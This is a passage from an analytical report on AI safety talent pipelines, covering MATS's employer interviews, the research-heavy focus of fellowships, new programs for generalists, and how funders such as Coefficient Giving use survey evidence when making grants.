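The interviews produced six suggestions for training programs. The first was to observe candidates for longer, because three months was often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. MATS has lengthened its extension for selected fellows, from four months in its spring 2024 round to six months in 2025. For autumn 2026, it offered 6 to 12 months and said that over 80% of fellows receive an extension. MATS had started lengthening the extension before these interviews, so they can't have been the original reason.

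Some organizations suggested the opposite, a four-week work trial that would let them screen four to five times as many people. If three months is too short to reveal independence, four weeks is too, so such a trial would be most useful for checking whether someone works well in a particular team. MATS's fellowships still lasted 10 to 12 weeks in 2026, but one of its mentors, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, was already using a similar format in winter 2023–24. His applicants took a month-long remote course ending in a short research project, which helped determine who joined the main program. Although this format was used to select fellows, an employer could also use it for hiring.

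The third proposal was for mentors to assess every fellow using a standard form, covering qualities such as research taste, speed, communication and independence. Employers had little use for ordinary academic references, since "every professor says their students are brilliant". MATS already had much of the information needed for these assessments. In winter 2023–24, it asked mentors to rate fellows' technical depth, breadth of knowledge, research taste and understanding of how their work would reduce risk. Kidd said in February 2026 that employers often ask MATS whom to hire, and that its recommendations draw on how fellows did at checkpoints during the program.

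Giving employers the mentors' ratings would be a small step, but the ratings, like academic references, may be too uniformly positive to help much. Mentors rated the case for further support at 8.1 out of 10 on average, and thought 77% of the fellows they assessed could publish as first author at a top conference within a year. They may have been right, given how selective MATS is, but they would have to use more of the scale to show an employer which of two fellows is better.

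Employers also wanted fellows to practice on large shared codebases, where they would have to understand other people's code and coordinate changes. MATS has raised its computing budget from $12,000 per fellow for its summer 2026 program to $24,000 for the next one. The larger budget pays for bigger experiments but doesn't by itself give fellows experience working on a production system.

For governance, the proposal was to place fellows where policy is made, for example in a congressional office, a government agency or a think tank. Many technically strong candidates didn't know how Congress differs from the executive branch or which agencies exist, and employers thought people learned such things mainly on the job. MATS has added Washington as a third location, and its summer 2026 fellows could work with the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. These steps only partly fulfill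 the proposal, because research with a government institute can teach a fellow how officials use evidence but isn't the same as helping to negotiate a policy.

The last proposal was a broader education in AI safety strategy, including forecasting and the assumptions behind different research agendas. MATS had tried workshops and reading groups many times, but few fellows took part, and compulsory sessions had also gone badly. Employers want fellows to have this education, but most fellows choose to do research instead, and those hoping to publish a paper in ten weeks have good reason to.

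Other fellowships can learn about employers' needs through personal contacts with MATS. Former MATS employees helped relaunch the Astra Fellowship, a research program in Berkeley. Kidd has advised Pivotal and SPAR, which runs remote projects, and he passes on the names of good mentors MATS has no room for. Dewi Erwan of BlueDot mentors in MATS's founders' track, according to MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research*. The interview findings have probably spread through these connections, but that doesn't show that any of these programs changed its design in response.

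### Surveyor, trainer and grant recipient

MATS has a financial stake in what employers tell it, because a shortage of researchers is a reason to fund a program that trains them. Both interview reports ended with thanks to MATS's funders and an invitation to donate. The second report also concluded that fellowships play a crucial role in hiring because they let employers see people at work, which is plausible but is also a conclusion MATS would benefit from if readers believed it.

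Some of the findings were inconvenient for MATS, which makes the reports more credible. Employers said that the usual length of a fellowship was too short to judge people properly. The reports also found a shortage of supervisors, which is awkward for a program that wants to expand, because more fellows could simply mean more applicants for the same jobs. Kidd estimated in 2025 that applications to MATS were growing by 80% a year, while the number of people working in AI safety research was growing by only 25%. He took this as a reason for more founders and training programs. MATS tries to address the supervisor shortage by choosing people who can quickly become research leaders themselves, which would help if enough of them do.

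The influence of MATS's main funder, Coefficient Giving, is harder to assess. Kidd said he had tried from the start to understand and reproduce how the funder made decisions. MATS asked the kind of experts Coefficient Giving consulted to help choose its mentors, and its funding from Coefficient Giving grew over time. When Jacob Haimes, the host of Into AI Safety, suggested that this might be a warning sign, Kidd denied that funding determined the choice. He said MATS had made its own decisions for at least two and a half years and Coefficient Giving trusted them, which made MATS "sort of a re-granter".

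The funder would have little reason to interfere if MATS relies on the same advisers, so Kidd may well be right that it doesn't. Senior researchers at a few organizations can advise the funder, help MATS choose mentors, mentor fellows, and tell MATS in an interview what kind of person they want to hire. If the advisers, mentors and interviewed employers all favor Iterators, that may be one group's opinion counted several times.

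A better test would be to compare the 2024 answers with the jobs employers later filled. A reader of the second report asked whether anyone had done this, and worried about what would happen if the expected jobs for Connectors and Amplifiers never appeared. The author replied that MATS hadn't formally assessed how well the 2024 findings held up. His impression was that the three types were still useful but the emphasis was shifting, with companies now looking for Iterators who had exceptional research taste or were partly Connectors. Judging by the past, he expected the new report's predictions to be "directionally correct" but subject to change, and he suggested checking them in two years.

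## Why do training programs turn out mostly junior researchers?

Employers had been asking for managers and operations staff for years, and leadership and strategy ranked first in the 2024 forum survey. Over the same period, most new training places went to early-career researchers.

### How lopsided is the training?

Zurek's spring 2026 review of published evidence puts the number of people finishing research fellowships that year at 2,000–2,500. *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers*, a post on generalists from the same spring, gives the same range and describes it as a projection for 20 named programs, based on public and private information and on actual figures through late 2024. The post also lists about seven programs for non-researchers, with around 300 fellows a year in total.

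The two groups overlap more than these totals suggest. The research list includes policy fellowships, such as the one at the Centre for the Governance of AI. The other list includes journalism and startup programs, as well as Pathfinder, which supports students who run university AI safety groups and mostly still want to become researchers. The places also differ a lot in what they offer. SPAR's projects, for example, are remote and part-time, and it expected to take well over 500 people in a single 2026 round, according to Kairos, which runs both SPAR and Pathfinder. Anyone who attends two programs in a year probably counts twice.

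Zurek also reported, from her own then-unpublished research, that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Some large programs accept a higher share. MATS (2026) had about 2,200 applicants for its summer cohort. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports roughly 120 places, which implies an acceptance rate of about 5.5%. SPAR's 6,000 applications for 500 or more places imply at least 8%. Many fellowships also admit fewer people than they have room for, so their low acceptance rates partly reflect high admission standards.

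Training programs serve policy better than operations. Zurek counted 15–20 governance fellowships and guessed that a few hundred people finish them each year. She found almost no recent public information about hiring at governance organizations, so it's hard to know whether these are the people employers want. Unpublished data she had seen pointed to a need for experienced political operators and for people who combine technical and policy knowledge. Many governance jobs also require someone to live in Washington or Brussels, hold the right citizenship or have a law degree, and a fellowship can't do much to help people meet those requirements.

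The gap between 300 fellows and 2,000 or more doesn't prove a mismatch, because the field employs far fewer people outside research. The same post estimates a few hundred, compared with a few thousand researchers. On those very rough numbers, there were at least as many training places for each existing job outside research as for each research job.

The better evidence concerns hiring. According to the post, a research vacancy typically attracts dozens of qualified applicants. A vacancy for a program manager or field-builder may attract hundreds of applications, but often only 0–5 come from people who are competent, committed to the mission and familiar enough with AI safety. These figures come from the writers' own experience and from organizations they chose not to name. The post also announced a program for generalists, so the writers had a reason to emphasize the gap.

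### Clay's argument about the research filter

Chris Clay offered an explanation in August 2025, drawing on about 30 hours of research and on conversations with people in the field. Clay had completed a selective fellowship for pre-university students and then spent six months applying to other programs without success.

Only three of the more than 20 full-time fellowships Clay found were for people who didn't want to do research, and each of those three accepted at most 2% of applicants. Research fellowships admit only people who are exceptionally good at research and want a career in it. Those who get in are especially motivated to stay in the field, so they make up much of the pool from which organizations later fill their other jobs. As a result, many people who now run organizations or work on policy were first selected as researchers and may be relying on their second-best skill. Someone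 at the 94th percentile in research would miss out on a fellowship but might be at the 99th percentile in advocacy.

Status reinforces this filter. Newcomers see research fellowships as the standard mark of success, and thousands apply every year, while very few people write to organizations offering other kinds of work. Clay thought many applicants were choosing research because it seemed the approved route, though it was probably the harder one for most of them.

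Fellowships then become a credential for jobs outside research. Clay imagined two applicants for a senior job managing people. Applicant A went through MATS, became a researcher and was promoted to research manager. Applicant B has an MBA and managed people at a technology company before discovering AI safety. Many employers will see A as more committed, even if B has pledged 10% of their income and started an AI safety group, and even though MATS was just a career step for A.

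A commenter with a lot of hiring experience would have chosen A anyway, because they had turned technical people into adequate managers before but couldn't give B enough technical understanding to set a research team's priorities. A mathematician who had worked in the civil service agreed. They had once taught mathematics to nontechnical staff at an EA organization, and every student had dropped out.

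This is a good objection when the job is to manage researchers, but a weak one for jobs in events, finance or communications. The experienced commenter also conceded part of Clay's point. They had hired at least four people who looked less committed than A or B, but thought two or three of them might have been rejected if whoever read their résumés hadn't understood what made them stand out. Employers know what doing well at MATS means, so its alumni don't face that risk.

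The same commenter disputed Clay's reading of the 2024 forum survey. Clay had described all seven of the most wanted skills as management or communications, but leadership and strategy, and government and policy expertise, are neither. Policy already had training programs, but leadership didn't, mainly because nobody knew how to teach it well. Neither the commenter nor Zurek had data on pay or status, but the commenter thought leadership was probably the highest-status work in the field. Zurek had the opposite impression, that leading an AI safety organization brings more risk and responsibility than research for little extra reward.

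Another commenter thought Clay had overlooked an easier route: taking an introductory course, doing a part-time project through a program like SPAR, and then applying again to the competitive fellowships. The commenter agreed that someone who doesn't want to be a researcher shouldn't have to do all this, and suggested part-time projects in other kinds of work. Someone replied that they weren't sure SPAR was still easy to enter.

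### What employers of generalists said in 2026

In 2026, two people with management backgrounds who were trying to move into AI safety asked employers about generalists. They contacted about 20 organizations, and 12 replied. Their first results came from seven interviews, including two with the same person, and one written answer. Most respondents were senior staff at field-building and governance organizations, so the results are weak evidence about technical research groups. The interviewers had originally wanted to create a fellowship for generalists, and they warned that this might have biased them toward finding a gap.

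Four respondents said directly that people were hired mainly through personal connections, and all but one of the others implied it. Open hiring rounds had often drawn few applicants, or applicants who didn't know the field well enough. One small research organization reported no shortage because it had recently filled its operations job through a referral. But someone who matches candidates with employers said that about half the roles they handled each year were close to operations.

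The respondents said that they lacked people with years of experience in management, government, communications or similar work, but that there might be no shortage of motivated junior generalists. If they're right, a fellowship that trains recent graduates in operations may leave those graduates competing for the same few entry-level jobs.

Respondents disagreed about whom to hire. Some put commitment to the mission first, because a committed person can learn about the field on the job. Others put professional skill first, reasoning that anyone willing to accept AI safety salaries has already shown some commitment. They came closest to agreeing about operations jobs, where most relied on a practical work test.

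A critic responded that the community can't define what its organizations need, and so writes the wrong job requirements and screens for the wrong things. The critic recommended looking at how much organizations spend on each kind of role and asking established industries how they solved their hiring problems. Employers' disagreement over whom to hire partly supports the critic's claim. Each employer may know what it wants, but a training program that serves all of them has no common standard to aim for. Spending data would help by showing which jobs organizations pay for, but it would miss the jobs they want to fill and can't.

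How quickly an outsider can learn the field also matters. Several respondents thought a senior professional could learn enough for most generalist roles in weeks. One described a hire with no AI safety experience who did so and then made their organization much more efficient. A reader who had run a small AI safety group doubted that this was typical without a lot of individual mentoring.

The same dispute arose over the spring post on generalists. A reader who ran programs at a think tank thought a good program manager could get up to speed in two or three weeks. One of the post's writers replied that this can take months and often fails, because a program manager at a small organization makes strategic decisions almost every week. They agreed that larger organizations can hire outsiders more easily because their jobs are narrower, so much of the disagreement may come from people picturing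 employers of different sizes.

### Other reasons to train junior researchers

Clay explains how a research filter sustains itself, but not why programs chose research in the first place. One likely reason is that research is easier to teach and judge in a short program. A fellow can finish a small project in ten weeks, and MATS had favored Iterators for a similar reason. Mistakes in research also do less harm. One of Clay's commenters pointed out that a weak research project mostly wastes a mentor's time, while bad operations work can damage the whole organization. Another participant had heard that employers were reluctant to take on inexperienced operations staff for this reason.

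Information security is a technical skill that employers clearly want. Zurek cites a count in which nearly half of the AI company vacancies on the 80,000 Hours job board called for it, but she found very few programs that prepare people for this work. Something besides the difficulty of teaching nontechnical skills must therefore have shaped what programs offer.

Students are also much cheaper to reach, and Kairos offers direct evidence of this. It still had only three staff in January 2026, and it designed its programs so that each extra participant cost little. Pathfinder grew from 15 student organizers a semester to more than 100, and SPAR grew fivefold after Kairos took it over. There is no similar network for experienced professionals, who are scattered across many employers and industries.

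Kairos had worried that students would take too long to become useful. It originally expected the participants it considers most promising, perhaps the top 10% at SPAR and the top 30% at Pathfinder, to need one to three years. It now estimates five to nine months for this group, partly because more of them are dropping out of university or leaving well-paid jobs to work on AI safety. Kairos saw the shorter estimate as a reason to expand its support for university groups.

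Research fellowships also produce results that are easy to show a funder. MATS advertises more than 630 researchers, 215 papers and 17,000 citations, while a program for chiefs of staff wouldn't be expected to produce papers or citations. Funders could still have evaluated such a program by its job placements. Kairos used an automated search, then checked each result by hand, to count about 80 people who had taken full-time AI safety jobs after its programs, and the same method would work for operations staff. Measurable results may have made research fellowships more attractive, but there's little direct evidence that funders chose them for that reason.

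Finally, a three-month fellowship can't give someone ten years of experience, so fellowships don't turn out experienced chief operating officers. But that doesn't explain why they trained so many junior researchers and so few junior program managers, or why they recruited so few people who already had the experience.

The cost of reaching students and the ease of judging research are the most convincing explanations for how the programs began. Clay's filter helps explain why they didn't change much once employers were asking for people other than junior researchers. More places of the same kind would also require more mentors, who were already scarce.

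### Programs for generalists

Of the training programs, the Generator Residency has the clearest link to employers' answers. Kairos runs this three-month program in Berkeley with Constellation, a research center that hosts many AI safety organizations. They announced it in the spring 2026 post on generalists, which drew on conversations with about 30 senior leaders over six months. This is *stated* influence, although it came from informal conversations and not a published survey.

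About 1,500 people applied to the residency and 27 took part, an acceptance rate of less than 2%. That made it at least as selective as the research fellowships it was meant to complement.

*What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* reports that two of the residents worked as chiefs of staff, one of them for a new organization, and another helped with recruiting and strategy at METR, which evaluates AI models. More than half worked on finding, training or connecting other people, for example by building a shared directory of candidates or supporting university groups. These projects may help employers fill jobs, but they give residents less practice at running an organization's daily operations. The organizers hoped to place most job-seeking residents in full-time roles within 12 months, so the results won't be clear until the summer of 2027.

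In February 2026, Kairos made generalists part of a broader change in its work. It attributes the change to what it had learned about talent shortages, more confidence in its abilities, and more available funding. It has since raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years and grown from three staff to 12. Kairos is also expanding SPAR and its university work, so it is adding generalist programs without cutting back on training junior researchers.

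Other programs soon adopted the diagnosis. Gen Stream is a one-week program in London where about 15 junior generalists complete work trials and build something for a partner organization. Its organizers see the Generator Residency as a later step for people with more experience. They warn that a cohort may not run if too few suitable people apply. MATS has a 12-week track for founders and field-builders, explaining that there are more promising ideas than "general managers" to champion them.

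The description of BlueDot Impact's online event *AI Safety Needs Generalists* cites two recent analyses that "converge on the same diagnosis". It then repeats the spring post's claim, about unnamed organizations, that research jobs attract dozens of qualified applicants and other jobs only a few. The programs may well be right about the shortage, but they aren't independent evidence of it when they rely on the same post.

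At least one new program began independently of that post. A representative of ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps, told Clay that the organization had created a nontechnical governance version of its bootcamp because it shared Clay's concern about the focus on research.

The Astra Fellowship has offered a few places for field-builders. Zurek held one and said it gave her a mentor, useful contacts and six months to learn the field full-time. Constellation, which runs the fellowship, has listed field-building among its project types, but Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* describes only two streams, one for empirical research and one for strategy and governance.

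The five-month strategy and governance stream was new in 2026 and had more than 25 mentors. Constellation created it partly because the organizations it hosted kept saying that candidates, even those from established programs, lacked strategic thinking and initiative. This is another case where a program said it was responding to employers. The stream accepts mid-career professionals from fields such as law, policy and national security, but only if they already have meaningful exposure to AI safety, such as an ERA or Pivotal fellowship. An experienced lawyer may therefore still need a junior fellowship to qualify, which is close to Clay's complaint.

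### Bringing in experienced professionals

Zurek names four organizations that help experienced people change careers: Successif, Probably Good, Consultants for Impact and High Impact Professionals. They mainly offer advice and events. In her view, nobody had yet found a way to reach large numbers of mid-career professionals and give them experience that employers recognize, as university groups do for students.

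A long residency is a poor fit for many of these people. One reader of the spring post pointed out that those with families, jobs and mortgages can't easily spend 6 to 12 weeks in California. Two Generator residents organized the Lateral Workshop, a free three-day event in Berkeley in September 2026, to introduce professionals from areas such as government, finance, law and operations to possible employers and tell them about grants for changing careers. Two other residents planned an eight-day program in Washington for 15 early- and mid-career technical people considering AI policy. Zurek had found that employers wanted a similar combination of technical and policy knowledge. Kairos also plans workshops for mid-career people.

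How well such short events work will depend on how long a senior manager needs to learn the field, which is disputed. If a few weeks is enough, three days of introductions and some follow-up could get them started. If it takes months, they will need an employer willing to pay them while they learn, which small organizations are the least able to do.

Some educational programs in AI safety avoid the problem by recruiting staff from their own volunteers and trainees. One organizer reported trouble hiring from outside the field because knowledge of it mattered so much. Their team found many of its best people by noticing which volunteers got things done, and later began holding volunteer days to find more. It also ran a short training for facilitators before one of its courses and hired a team from the participants. This approach lets an employer watch people work before giving them an important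 job, but it misses those who don't have time to volunteer.

Joe Hajj, another Generator resident, worked on the shortage of managers by training people who already had the job. New managers in AI safety usually get no training, so Hajj interviewed more than ten managers about their difficulties, wrote a curriculum based on their answers, and began testing it in a series of workshops. His interviews were a small talent-needs survey that led directly to a course. Because the participants are already employed, the course avoids the hardest step for the other programs, which is getting participants hired.

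## How have grantmakers used survey answers?

The largest funder of AI safety mostly cites surveys of people who entered the field, rather than surveys of the employers who hire them, when it explains its field-building grants. Which group a funder asks matters because the two give different answers.

The fullest early explanation is Claire Zabel's *Update from Open Philanthropy’s Longtermist EA Movement-Building team*, from March 2022. Zabel led the Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) team that funded efforts to bring people into work on the long-term future, including AI safety. The team committed about $17 million in 2019, $26 million in 2020 and $60 million in 2021, and by the time of the update had passed $65 million for 2022.

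Zabel argued that these grants were valuable because most projects in the area lacked suitable people who shared the projects' goals. Employers had said much the same in 80,000 Hours surveys since 2016, but Zabel presented the point as personal experience and didn't cite the surveys. The team's view matches the survey results, but because Open Philanthropy staff also took part in the surveys, it may have shaped those results as much as the reverse.

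### Spending money to save time

If people are scarcer than money, a funder should accept less good per dollar to get more good per hour of people's time. Zabel compared grants to 80,000 Hours with scholarships as ways to steer people toward more useful careers. The grants pay for full-time advisers, whose time is scarce, while scholarships go straight to students and take up little of anyone else's time. Zabel thought scholarships usually did less good per dollar but could do more per hour of work by people in EA, so the team began to estimate results per hour.

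The team also spent less time judging proposals and more time creating programs people could apply to, such as undergraduate scholarships, grants for developing courses, and early-career funding. It already knew its regular grantees, and a funder learns much less from a fifth evaluation of the same group than from the first. Most of these groups would have qualified anyway because more money was available. Zabel regretted not making the change sooner and thought the team had asked grantees for too much information for too long.

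The team had some evidence that its earlier grants worked. It had checked whether people doing promising work credited the projects it funded, and enough of them did, sometimes without being prompted. This test measures whether a grantee brings people into the field, but not whether those people have the skills employers lack.

### Asking people what brought them in

That evidence appears to come largely from a survey that Open Philanthropy ran between September and November 2020. Rose writes in *Introduction & Takeaways* that the survey was meant to inform grants that would support people doing this kind of work and increase their number. Rose and Zabel invited people whom they or their advisers expected to have especially valuable careers. They asked the 217 who took part what had most increased their own expected impact on the world.

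Before the survey, Rose and Zabel thought it plausible that a few field-building efforts had more than 100 times the impact of the rest. Respondents spread the credit much more evenly. Among the 34 items the survey listed, organizations got 60–70% of the credit, books and other content 20–30%, and local groups and discussion platforms 10–20%. University groups got most of the credit for groups, and those at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard alone got 40–55% of it. Rose saw this as a hint that groups at universities like Princeton and MIT could achieve much more.

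A funder deciding which student groups to support can use these results directly, but they come almost entirely from success stories. The sample left out people who lost interest and people who might have joined if approached differently. Most of the influences probably dated from 2015 to 2018. Rose treated the findings as one input among many, and the published report announced no change in grantmaking policy.

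Zabel's plans for 2022 fit the survey results in one respect. Respondents had first heard about EA or related ideas at age 20 on average, but thought 16 would have been the best age for them. Zabel expected the team to do more with high school students and to work more directly on undergraduate groups.

The team ran a similar survey in 2023 with 329 people, including staff at AI companies and safety organizations. Asya Bergal, who works on the team, reports in *The case for AI safety capacity building work* (2026) that 60% of them listed a program or organization the team was funding among the four most important influences on their careers. A quarter named a university group, 20% named 80,000 Hours, and 12% named an EA Global or EAGx conference. Bergal says the two surveys were meant to help evaluate the team's grants and inform the funder's view of field-building as a whole. This is *stated*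 influence, but Bergal describes it in general terms and doesn't tie the results to a particular grant.

The 60% figure is encouraging, but it doesn't measure how many people the grants added to the field. Someone can sincerely list a university group as a major influence even if they would have entered AI safety without it. The team also funded so many of the well-known programs that most people who credited any program would probably have named one of its grantees.

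The results also lag behind the growth of new programs. Only six respondents, or 2%, named MATS, which had run its first full-scale program the year before. A funder that followed the ranking alone would have given MATS little, but by 2026 Bergal listed it among the team's biggest grantees.

### Why the two kinds of survey favor different grants

Suppose a funder can pay for either more university groups or a program that turns experienced managers into chiefs of staff at AI safety organizations. Survey results from people already in the field will favor the university groups, because many respondents came through one, while hardly anyone will credit a chief-of-staff program because few have existed. Employers might well favor the chief-of-staff program, since they have trouble filling those jobs. But they don't know whether it would work, or how many managers would leave their current careers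 to join it.

To choose what to fund, a funder would need to ask both entrants, who can help it estimate how many people a program brings in, and employers, who can help it estimate how much those people are needed. If it asks only entrants, it risks paying for more of whatever worked before.

That risk increases if the work is changing. In the LessWrong discussion of *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, one commenter said they would already have given less priority to recruiting people at an early stage, because AI systems were becoming so capable at AI research. Another replied that very little of AI safety workers' impact came from their research, and that smart newcomers could use AI to catch up. Neither a survey about how people entered the field in 2018 nor a list of this year's vacancies can settle that disagreement.

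Zabel had worried in 2022 about a related bias toward projects with impressive numbers, which the team might favor over targeted help for a few exceptionally promising people. A program that reaches hundreds of students will usually get more mentions in an entrant survey than one that helps five people change careers, even if employers badly need those five.

### When funders and employers answered together

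The Meta Coordination Forum put funders, career advisers and employers in the same survey. According to *michel's quick takes*, the forum was meant for senior staff at organizations including CEA, 80,000 Hours and Open Philanthropy's capacity-building team, as Zabel's team was later called. Those invited to answer the 2023 questionnaire included Zabel and people whose organizations the team funded.

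On average, respondents that year wanted 23% of EA's resources to go to community- and field-building and 68% to direct work on problems. They also rated how much their organization's priorities ended up deferring to Open Philanthropy, from 1 (no deference) to 7 (total deference). The average was 4.4, compared with 2.1 for CEA. If grantees partly take their priorities from the funder, the funder learns less from their agreement than it might seem.

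The separate 2023 survey of 19 AI safety experts was closer to a list of what the field lacked. Justen and colleagues asked which groups should get more AI safety outreach, given how hard each was to reach. Information security experts ranked first, followed by academics in machine learning or computer science and promising doctoral students in machine learning. Respondents who worked on governance ranked current policymakers second.

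A commenter on the results asked whether these organizations expected to hire, say, ten information security experts, or thought the work was important and wanted someone else to fund it. A grantmaker needs to know this too, because if the jobs don't exist, it has to pay for them as well as the training, or the people it trains will have nowhere to work.

The same experts suggested field-building projects, including programs for senior professionals, a journal, courses, a media campaign and office space. Nobody asked them to rate one another's suggestions, so a funder couldn't tell which ones had wide support.

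In 2024, forum respondents rated how valuable various skills would be for EA as a whole over the next five years. On a scale from 1 to 7, leadership and strategy averaged 6.8 and philosophical training averaged 3.0. Management, media work, and government and policy expertise also scored well. The median respondent thought outreach to current policymakers was five times as valuable as outreach to undergraduates at top-20 universities, and outreach to very rich people 7.5 times as valuable.

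These answers favor priorities other than the student groups that entrants had credited. But Rethink Priorities warned that the forum had invited some people because they worked in communications or fundraising, which may have raised the scores for reaching the media and the rich. The answers are also about EA as a whole, so they don't show that an AI safety funder should cut its support for student groups.

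### How much money could organizations use?

The 2024 survey also asked respondents to imagine a new, very large donor offering their organization a one-year grant, and to say how much the organization could take before an extra dollar did less than half as much good as it does now. The answers totaled $86.25 million, with a median of $5 million and an average of about $7.8 million, which implies that the total covers 11 organizations.

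Organizations that wanted more skilled people also thought they could spend a lot more money. But the forum brought them together with a funder, which gave them a reason to estimate high amounts, and they had 30 minutes for the entire survey.

The survey answers also supported an even stronger argument for field-building grants. Respondents said on average that a person as promising as their typical junior hire would be worth about $2 million to the EA community over a lifetime, and a typical senior hire about $7.3 million. Rethink Priorities pointed out that a project that recruited just one such junior person a year would seem to justify a budget of $2 million, and a project with a 10% chance of doing so would seem to justify $200,000. It added that this doesn't necessarily follow, since a funder might adjust for risk or have better uses for the money.

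Vasco, who commented on the results, thought respondents were overvaluing extra people compared with extra money. Employers can usually hire the next-best candidate, so adding one person to the talent pool is worth less than filling a job. This gives funders a good reason not to base budgets on the $2 million figure. The argument applies less to recruits who can do jobs that would otherwise stay empty, so funders would want to know which jobs those are.

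When the EA Infrastructure Fund recommended a grant for the survey, it warned that readers might defer to the results without considering whether they applied to their own situation.

### From a reported shortage to a call for applicants

The clearest link between employers' needs and a funder's decision is in AI governance. In *AI Governance Talent Profiles We'd Like to See*, Hazell (2023) described 12 kinds of people he hoped would apply to Open Philanthropy's program for career development and transitions. The program pays for things like graduate study, unpaid internships and career exploration. Hazell wrote that the list "partially stems from" his recent conversations with many AI governance experts about talent needs.

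The stated influence is on an invitation to apply, not on the grants that followed, and the experts weren't necessarily employers. Still, the list shows how this kind of evidence can shift a funder's attention. Hazell wanted a hardware engineer from a company like Nvidia or TSMC, an information security specialist from a major technology company, a lawyer who knew technology or liability law, and a policy professional with years of experience in Washington. Several profiles describe mid-career people, whom a university group would be unlikely to reach.

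Information security appears again in Coefficient Giving's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, an open call for field-building proposals, including training programs, events, groups, media and career advice. Coefficient Giving says it has already supported a number of programs in technical alignment research, and suggests that compute governance (policy on the chips and data centers used for AI) and information security may be relatively neglected. One of the call's hypothetical examples is an online course to help software engineers move into AI security.

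This matches what the AI safety experts said in 2023, but the call doesn't cite an employer survey. It also depends on somebody proposing such a course. Information security programs were still rare in spring 2026, even though the gap had been clearly identified.

### Can a funder pay for "operations"?

Oliver Habryka, a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, rejected one of the best-known survey findings as a basis for grants. In 2019 the fund, which funds individuals and small projects, invited applications for its June round. The invitation gave the example of a web app that might solve an "operations bottleneck" at organizations working on existential risk. A LessWrong reader asked what operations problems these organizations had.

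Habryka replied that he wasn't a fan of the phrase. He said people used "operations" for a wide range of skills that barely overlapped. He thought many of the jobs were demanding, but that employers hoped to fill them with people who would accept little autonomy and fairly low pay. He agreed that organizations needed specific skills, but didn't believe they all lacked one general "operations skillset". Without a shared need, he thought, it was much harder to build anything that would help all of them.

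The objection is stronger against a grant than against career advice. A reader who hears that operations staff are scarce can look at the vacancies and see which ones fit. A funder that pays for an operations course has to choose what the course teaches, and bookkeeping lessons don't help an employer that wants a chief of staff. Habryka's point about pay also matters, because training won't fill a job whose terms put off the people who could do it.

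His alternative was to ask the best people in the field which projects were missing, then publish a summary with his own opinion. This is still a kind of survey, but the answers are closer to projects a funder can pay for.

The fund also learned about shortages from individual applicants. In its April 2019 grant decisions, the Long Term Future Fund (2019) wrote that Ought, a nonprofit working on AI alignment, seemed to need hires more than money. It gave Ought a grant anyway, partly because nearly all of Ought's money came from two sources.

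### Who got the money?

MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists about $4 million in donations from Coefficient Giving in 2024. For 2025, it lists about $20 million from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money. That was roughly 96% of the cash donations MATS listed for the year.

Although MATS both surveys employers and trains people for them, the only evidence that its reports brought in this money is timing, and that evidence is weak. No public document links any of these payments to what employers said. A payment of $3 million arrived in June 2024, the month after MATS published its first interview report, but the funder may well have decided on it earlier. The 2025 payments came between May and September, before MATS's second round of interviews.

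Coefficient Giving's support for Kairos is a similar case. Kairos had cited talent shortages as a reason to add programs for generalists, so funding it fits what employers were asking for. But in March 2026, Bergal publicly praised Kairos for remote research projects, university groups and workshops for promising young people. Bergal thought the evidence for all three was "massive" and pointed to the career stories of people who had attended such programs. No public document shows whether the need for generalists affected the funding.

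Bergal's team had 11 staff and gave away more than $150 million in 2025. Bergal thought many people whom leading research and policy organizations were about to hire would do more good by starting a field-building organization or joining one early. Employers looking for researchers and managers might disagree. The funder has its own view of where people should go, and might not change it even if a survey showed strong demand elsewhere.

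### Looking for founders instead of waiting for proposals

By 2026 Coefficient Giving had gone much further in the direction Zabel described. Its May recruiting post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, said it expected to make about $1 billion in AI grants that year with money from Good Ventures. Dozens of other philanthropists hoped to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years.

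Coefficient Giving saw a lack of projects as the main obstacle. Its *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* says that perhaps most of the activities that would help have no significant project behind them, mainly because funders don't receive promising applications. Examples include policy work in neglected countries and better specifications of how AI models should behave.

Grantmakers increasingly choose a gap themselves, look for a founder, and help the new organization get started. Surveys of existing employers are a poor guide to these gaps because they don't cover jobs at organizations that don't exist yet. This approach takes far more staff time per dollar granted than reviewing applications, and Coefficient Giving closed one of its calls for proposals to free up staff for it.

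### Are grantmakers now the scarcest people?

Julian Hazell, who had left Coefficient Giving to become head of AI strategy at the Astralis Foundation, estimated that only 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants. The claim that the field badly needs more grantmakers comes mostly from people trying to hire them. These employers know their own workload, but they also want applicants.

Coefficient Giving said that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. If it hired one fewer person, that money would usually go unused for another year. It often hired fewer people than planned, and it extended the deadline for this hiring round because too few people had applied.

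One commenter, Scott, could name five organizations that he thought could each use another $10 million well. He had sometimes worked as a temporary grantmaker for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose recruits investigate for a month or two and then distribute millions of dollars. He asked why, if this approach works, Coefficient Giving needed more staff before it could spend its money.

Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote the recruiting post, gave several possible reasons. An organization might want money from other donors to avoid depending on one. It might have good uses for more money that didn't meet Coefficient Giving's standard. Or it might be waiting for a review that nobody had time to do. Only the last reason involves a shortage of grantmakers. In the second case, Coefficient Giving could spend more by lowering its standard.

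Another commenter tried to check the claim with arithmetic. About 1,400 people working on AI safety and 50 grantmakers would mean 28 workers per grantmaker, or roughly three organizations of ten people. That load seemed light to the commenter, especially since many grants are renewals and many AI safety workers have jobs at companies that don't need grants. A Coefficient Giving employee replied that 1,400 was probably too low, and that the ratio left out people who could enter the field if funded. For example, a colleague had worked closely with Heron AI Security on a shortlist of urgent security problems and on new programs to address them.

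The reply has some merit, because finding a founder takes much longer than approving a renewal. But it means the shortage depends on how the funder has chosen to work. There is good evidence, including the closed call and the unfilled positions, that Coefficient Giving needs more staff for its current strategy. That evidence gives much weaker support to the claim that the whole field lacks grantmakers more than it lacks managers or founders.

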